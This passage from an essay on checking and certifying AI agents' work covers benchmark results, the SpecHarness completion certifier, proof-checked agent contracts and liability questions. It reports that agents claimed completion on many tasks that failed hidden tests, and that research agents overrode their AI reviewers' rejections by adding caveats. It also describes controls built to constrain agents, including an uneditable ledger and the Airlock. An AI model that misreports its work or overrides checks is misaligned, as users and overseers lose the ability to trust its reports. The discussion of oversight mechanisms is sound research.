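Seven models attempted 87 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to produce files such as a web page with charts. Each task came with written guidance on how to do that kind of work. A language model divided these instructions into 509 separate directions. Working alone, the agents satisfied between 79.6 and 86.4 per cent of the directions. A task had about six directions on average, and missing one could be enough to fail it. The share of tasks the agents claimed to have completed was 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points higher than the share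 that passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

Li and colleagues then ran the same models with their own system, SpecHarness. In the table, a false completion is a task that ended as complete but failed the hidden tests. All figures are percentages of the 87 tasks.

| Model | Passed, alone | Passed, with SpecHarness | False completions, alone | False completions, with SpecHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
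| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.3 | 85.1 | 28.7 | 6.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.0 | 81.6 | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 79.3 | 37.9 | 12.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.9 | 67.8 | 32.2 | 14.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.5 | 69.0 | 29.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 54.0 | 65.5 | 36.8 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9 | 63.2 | 33.3 | 16.1 |
| Average | 61.1 | 73.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 |

Without SpecHarness, the passes and false completions for each of the top three models add up to 100 per cent. These models claimed success on every task, so a user could not tell from the claim whether a particular task had succeeded. Li and colleagues state that every valid run without SpecHarness ended in such a claim, but for the other four models the two figures add up to only 86 to 93 per cent, so either the statement or some of the numbers must be wrong. This doesn't affect the main finding, since even the smallest gap is nearly 29 points.

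### How SpecHarness decides what is done

SpecHarness takes the decision about completion away from the agent:

1. Before the work starts, a language model lists the requirements in everything the agent will see and links each one to its source.
2. A requirement becomes mandatory only if a program can check it reliably. Vague or subjective ones remain as advice. The 87 tasks produced 250 mandatory requirements.
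3. The agent plans and works as usual. For 44 per cent of the mandatory requirements, SpecHarness can block a forbidden action before it happens. For the rest, it checks the effect afterwards.
4. The checking program examines the files themselves and records a pass or a failure in a ledger that the agent can't edit.
5. Each entry applies only to the versions of the files that the program checked. If the agent changes one of them, the entry lapses.
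6. The agent may finish only when every mandatory requirement has a current pass. Until then, it gets a list of failures to repair.

Under the fifth rule, a pass no longer counts if the work changes after the inspection, as when a plumber cuts through a wall that the architect has already approved. Li and colleagues tested the rule by making 248 changes to files and other things that earlier passes depended on. The old passes still counted every time with the rule off but never with it on, and about 96 per cent of the tasks affected under the rule recovered after repairs.

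They also removed parts of the system one at a time, using GPT-5.6 Sol. When the ledger no longer determined whether a task was complete, the pass rate fell only from 85.1 to 81.6 per cent, but false completions rose from 6.9 to 25.3 per cent. Most of the improvement in the reports therefore seems to have come from changing how completion was decided, while the checks and repairs did more to improve the work. The evidence is only suggestive, because the versions used different amounts of computing.

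A certifier can also be too strict. When Li and colleagues let unreliable checks block completion, false completions fell a little further, to 5.7 per cent. But the system then failed about 10 per cent of the tasks the agent had passed by itself, compared with about 3 per cent under the normal rules.

SpecHarness used about 1.5 times as many tokens as the agents alone and took about 1.2 times as long, not counting the preparation of the requirements. It also raised the average pass rate from 86.2 to 91.3 per cent on GuideBench, a set of 1,042 decisions that agents had to make under written guidelines.

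The tasks took around 70,000 tokens each, so they were much shorter than a three-day job. A longer job would have many more requirements that depend on one another. Across the seven models, 164 attempts still failed under SpecHarness. In 35, the problem was something the system couldn't enforce, and in another 28, the benchmark's tests conflicted with the system's checks.

SpecHarness also treats the instructions as correct, so it would miss the mistake about lire, just as an auditor with only the mapping would.

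### Research that the agents' own reviewers rejected

Much work can't be checked by a program. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test that the research group Epoch AI ran in October. Agents had to invent a method of training AI models that was as good as one in a recent paper they hadn't seen. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time. Their best attempts achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a warning about AI's claims of success.

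Any such claim could at least be checked against a number in this case. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines work that only an expert could judge. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would grade a conference submission.

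The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Among other faults, the papers' conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The sample was small, and the authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

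As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, then submitted the papers with hours left and more than half of the model budget unused. An independent check is no use if the agent can overrule it. A harness that blocked them from finishing could have forced them to keep working, though they might only have added more caveats.

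Both papers also broke the conference's technical rules, which included a limit on length. A program could have enforced that limit, but it couldn't have detected that the agents' evidence was too weak, so somebody who understands the subject still has to accept or reject this kind of work. Newer models' work still needs this review. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models in November on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

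### What can an agent forfeit?

A builder who ignores a leaking roof loses his retention and may face a lawsuit. An agent owns nothing, so neither threat applies to it. The user doesn't need retention to bring the agent back, because it will repair a fault whenever asked, provided the user has kept the records it needs. But the user lacks the money that retention would provide to put the damage right.

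In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose financial safeguards for a market in which people and AI agents hire one another. An automatic contract holds the client's payment in escrow until the work passes. The agent's side also deposits a stake before starting. The client can dispute the result within a fixed period by depositing an equal sum, and a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses the money. After that period, an error can still damage the agent's reputation, but nobody has to pay for it.

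The stake has to be somebody else's money, presumably the money of the company that offers the agent. This could still work, because the company can test its agent more carefully or turn down jobs the agent does badly. But agents do the work so cheaply that insuring it can easily cost more than the work itself. Suppose the invoice job costs $600 in computing, and a serious mistake would cost $40,000 in corrections and refunds. A 5 per cent retention would be $30, while a stake that covered the damage would be about 67 times the fee. If one job in fifty went that badly, the company would have to add $800 to the price of each job to break even.

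The dispute period also favours the provider, since the work counts as successful unless the client objects, whereas an architect has to certify a building explicitly. If the period were 30 days, a mistake in paid invoices that only the auditors would notice might be found too late to dispute. The period should depend on how long defects take to appear, as it does for roofs.

Tomašev and colleagues don't report any trial of these ideas. Their most practical suggestion for a single user is to require explicit confirmation before an agent takes an irreversible step.

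### Preventing a breach instead of punishing it

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) doubt that penalties can bind an agent. They argue that even if the law gave agents obligations, an agent wouldn't necessarily care about breaking them. They propose making breaches impossible instead.

In this system, the two sides write the contract in a formal language that a computer can check. The agent works inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, which controls all the agent's tools. Before each action, the agent has to supply a proof that the action keeps every clause of the contract, whatever happens in response. Finding this proof is the hard part. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

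Their example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit no more than €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee. When the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. It also rejects a request for payment while the visa is pending. Once the agent has booked the nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family, so the family can't withhold it unfairly. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days run out, the family gets the money back.

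Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold even if the agent is malicious, assuming that the Airlock's software works and the tool descriptions are accurate. An AI model that both sides choose beforehand rates the hotel, and its rating counts as true. A family could therefore end up in a dreadful hotel that the model rated 8 and have no claim.

For the invoices, such a contract would be very good at preventing a few serious mistakes, like changing the old database, loading payments before the user releases them or sending a bill to a customer. Simpler limits on the agent's access could prevent most of these too. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't fix a contract with the wrong terms.

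### The user, the developer or both

When a mistake such as a wrong bill reaches a customer, the company that sent it usually has to compensate the customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a refund, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

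The company may then try to recover its loss from the agent's developer. There are good arguments for letting it. The developer can correct a fault for every user at once and spread the cost among them, and the user can't inspect the model. But the developer can't know which customers are father and son. If it had to pay for every bad result, careful users would pay for careless ones through higher prices. Software contracts also commonly limit how much the supplier will pay.

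A division like the one in *Spearin* seems fairer. The user would answer for the instructions, and the developer would answer for an agent that departs from a clear instruction. Neither side could easily win a dispute over an instruction as vague as "Handle old currencies sensibly", which gives users another reason to avoid writing them. Applying this division requires evidence of what the instructions were at the time and what the agent did, so the user should keep the numbered versions of the mapping and the harness's record after the job ends.

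### One name in a team of agents

Blame is harder to assign when several agents share a job. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding "liability firebreaks" to long chains of delegation, points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything the agents below it do or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent that accepts responsibility can compensate people only if there is money behind it.

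Clear roles may still help prevent mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues argue that such roles limit the diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to somebody else. The Hyatt Regency's engineers and fabricator each thought the other was designing the connections, and a name beside that task on the drawings might have prevented the mistake.

If one agent in the invoice job converts records and another loads payments, the user should specify in one line of the instructions which agent must report possible duplicate customers.

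### An acceptance record for the invoices

The user can now write the equivalent of a certificate. Suppose the check at the first hold point revealed the mistake about lire, the user corrected the mapping, and the final checks found no further errors. The record might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work covered | 240,000 invoices in the new database, as saved at 4 p.m. on Thursday, under version 3 of the mapping. Any later change needs a new check. |
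| Checked by program | Every invoice's number, customer, date, amount and status, and every customer's balance. The lines of every invoice, before the agent loaded the payments. The agent couldn't change the checking programs. |
| Checked by hand | 300 invoices against the copies customers received. The user checked 200 in dollars and 70 in marks. A colleague who hadn't worked on the mapping checked 30 in lire. No errors. |
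| Exceptions accepted | 1,200 invoices have the year added to their numbers. 85 long descriptions continue in the notes field. |
| Not checked | Descriptions on invoices outside the hand sample. 300 pairs of customers who may be the same, all still separate. Bills printed by the new program, apart from one test. |
| Remaining doubt | With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1.5 per cent of dollar invoices, 4.2 per cent of mark invoices and 9.5 per cent of lire invoices have an error that a reader would notice. |
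| Responsible | The user, for the mapping and for getting defects repaired. The head of accounts, for the decision to start billing. |
| How to undo | Return to the old program, which stays available until the auditors have finished. Last tested on a copy on Thursday. |

The colleague checks the lire invoices because the user wrote the mapping and, like an architect whose design is failing, may not see what is wrong with it. The head of accounts decides when to bill because the user might otherwise feel pressure to leave something out of the "Not checked" row so that billing can start on Friday.

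The row also protects the user. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain of agents merely to absorb the blame for results they have no real control over. An employee who signs for 240,000 invoices after eight hours of checking is close to that position, while an employee who signs for 300 invoices and a list of program checks has promised only what a person can do in a day.

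Until the company sends its first bill, undoing the move is easy. Staff keep using the old program, enter any payments that have arrived since the agent's last update, and set the new database aside. Once billing starts, some invoices and payments exist only in the new program, and somebody would have to enter them in the old one by hand. At 200 new entries a day and a minute each, ten days of billing would take about 33 hours to re-enter.

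The company can keep that number down by first billing a few hundred customers, including the father and the son, and waiting a week for complaints. The new program should also export each day's entries in a form that the old one can read, so that nobody has to type them in. Since holding back 5 per cent of an agent's pay would serve no purpose, the company can instead delay shutting down the old program until defects have had time to appear.
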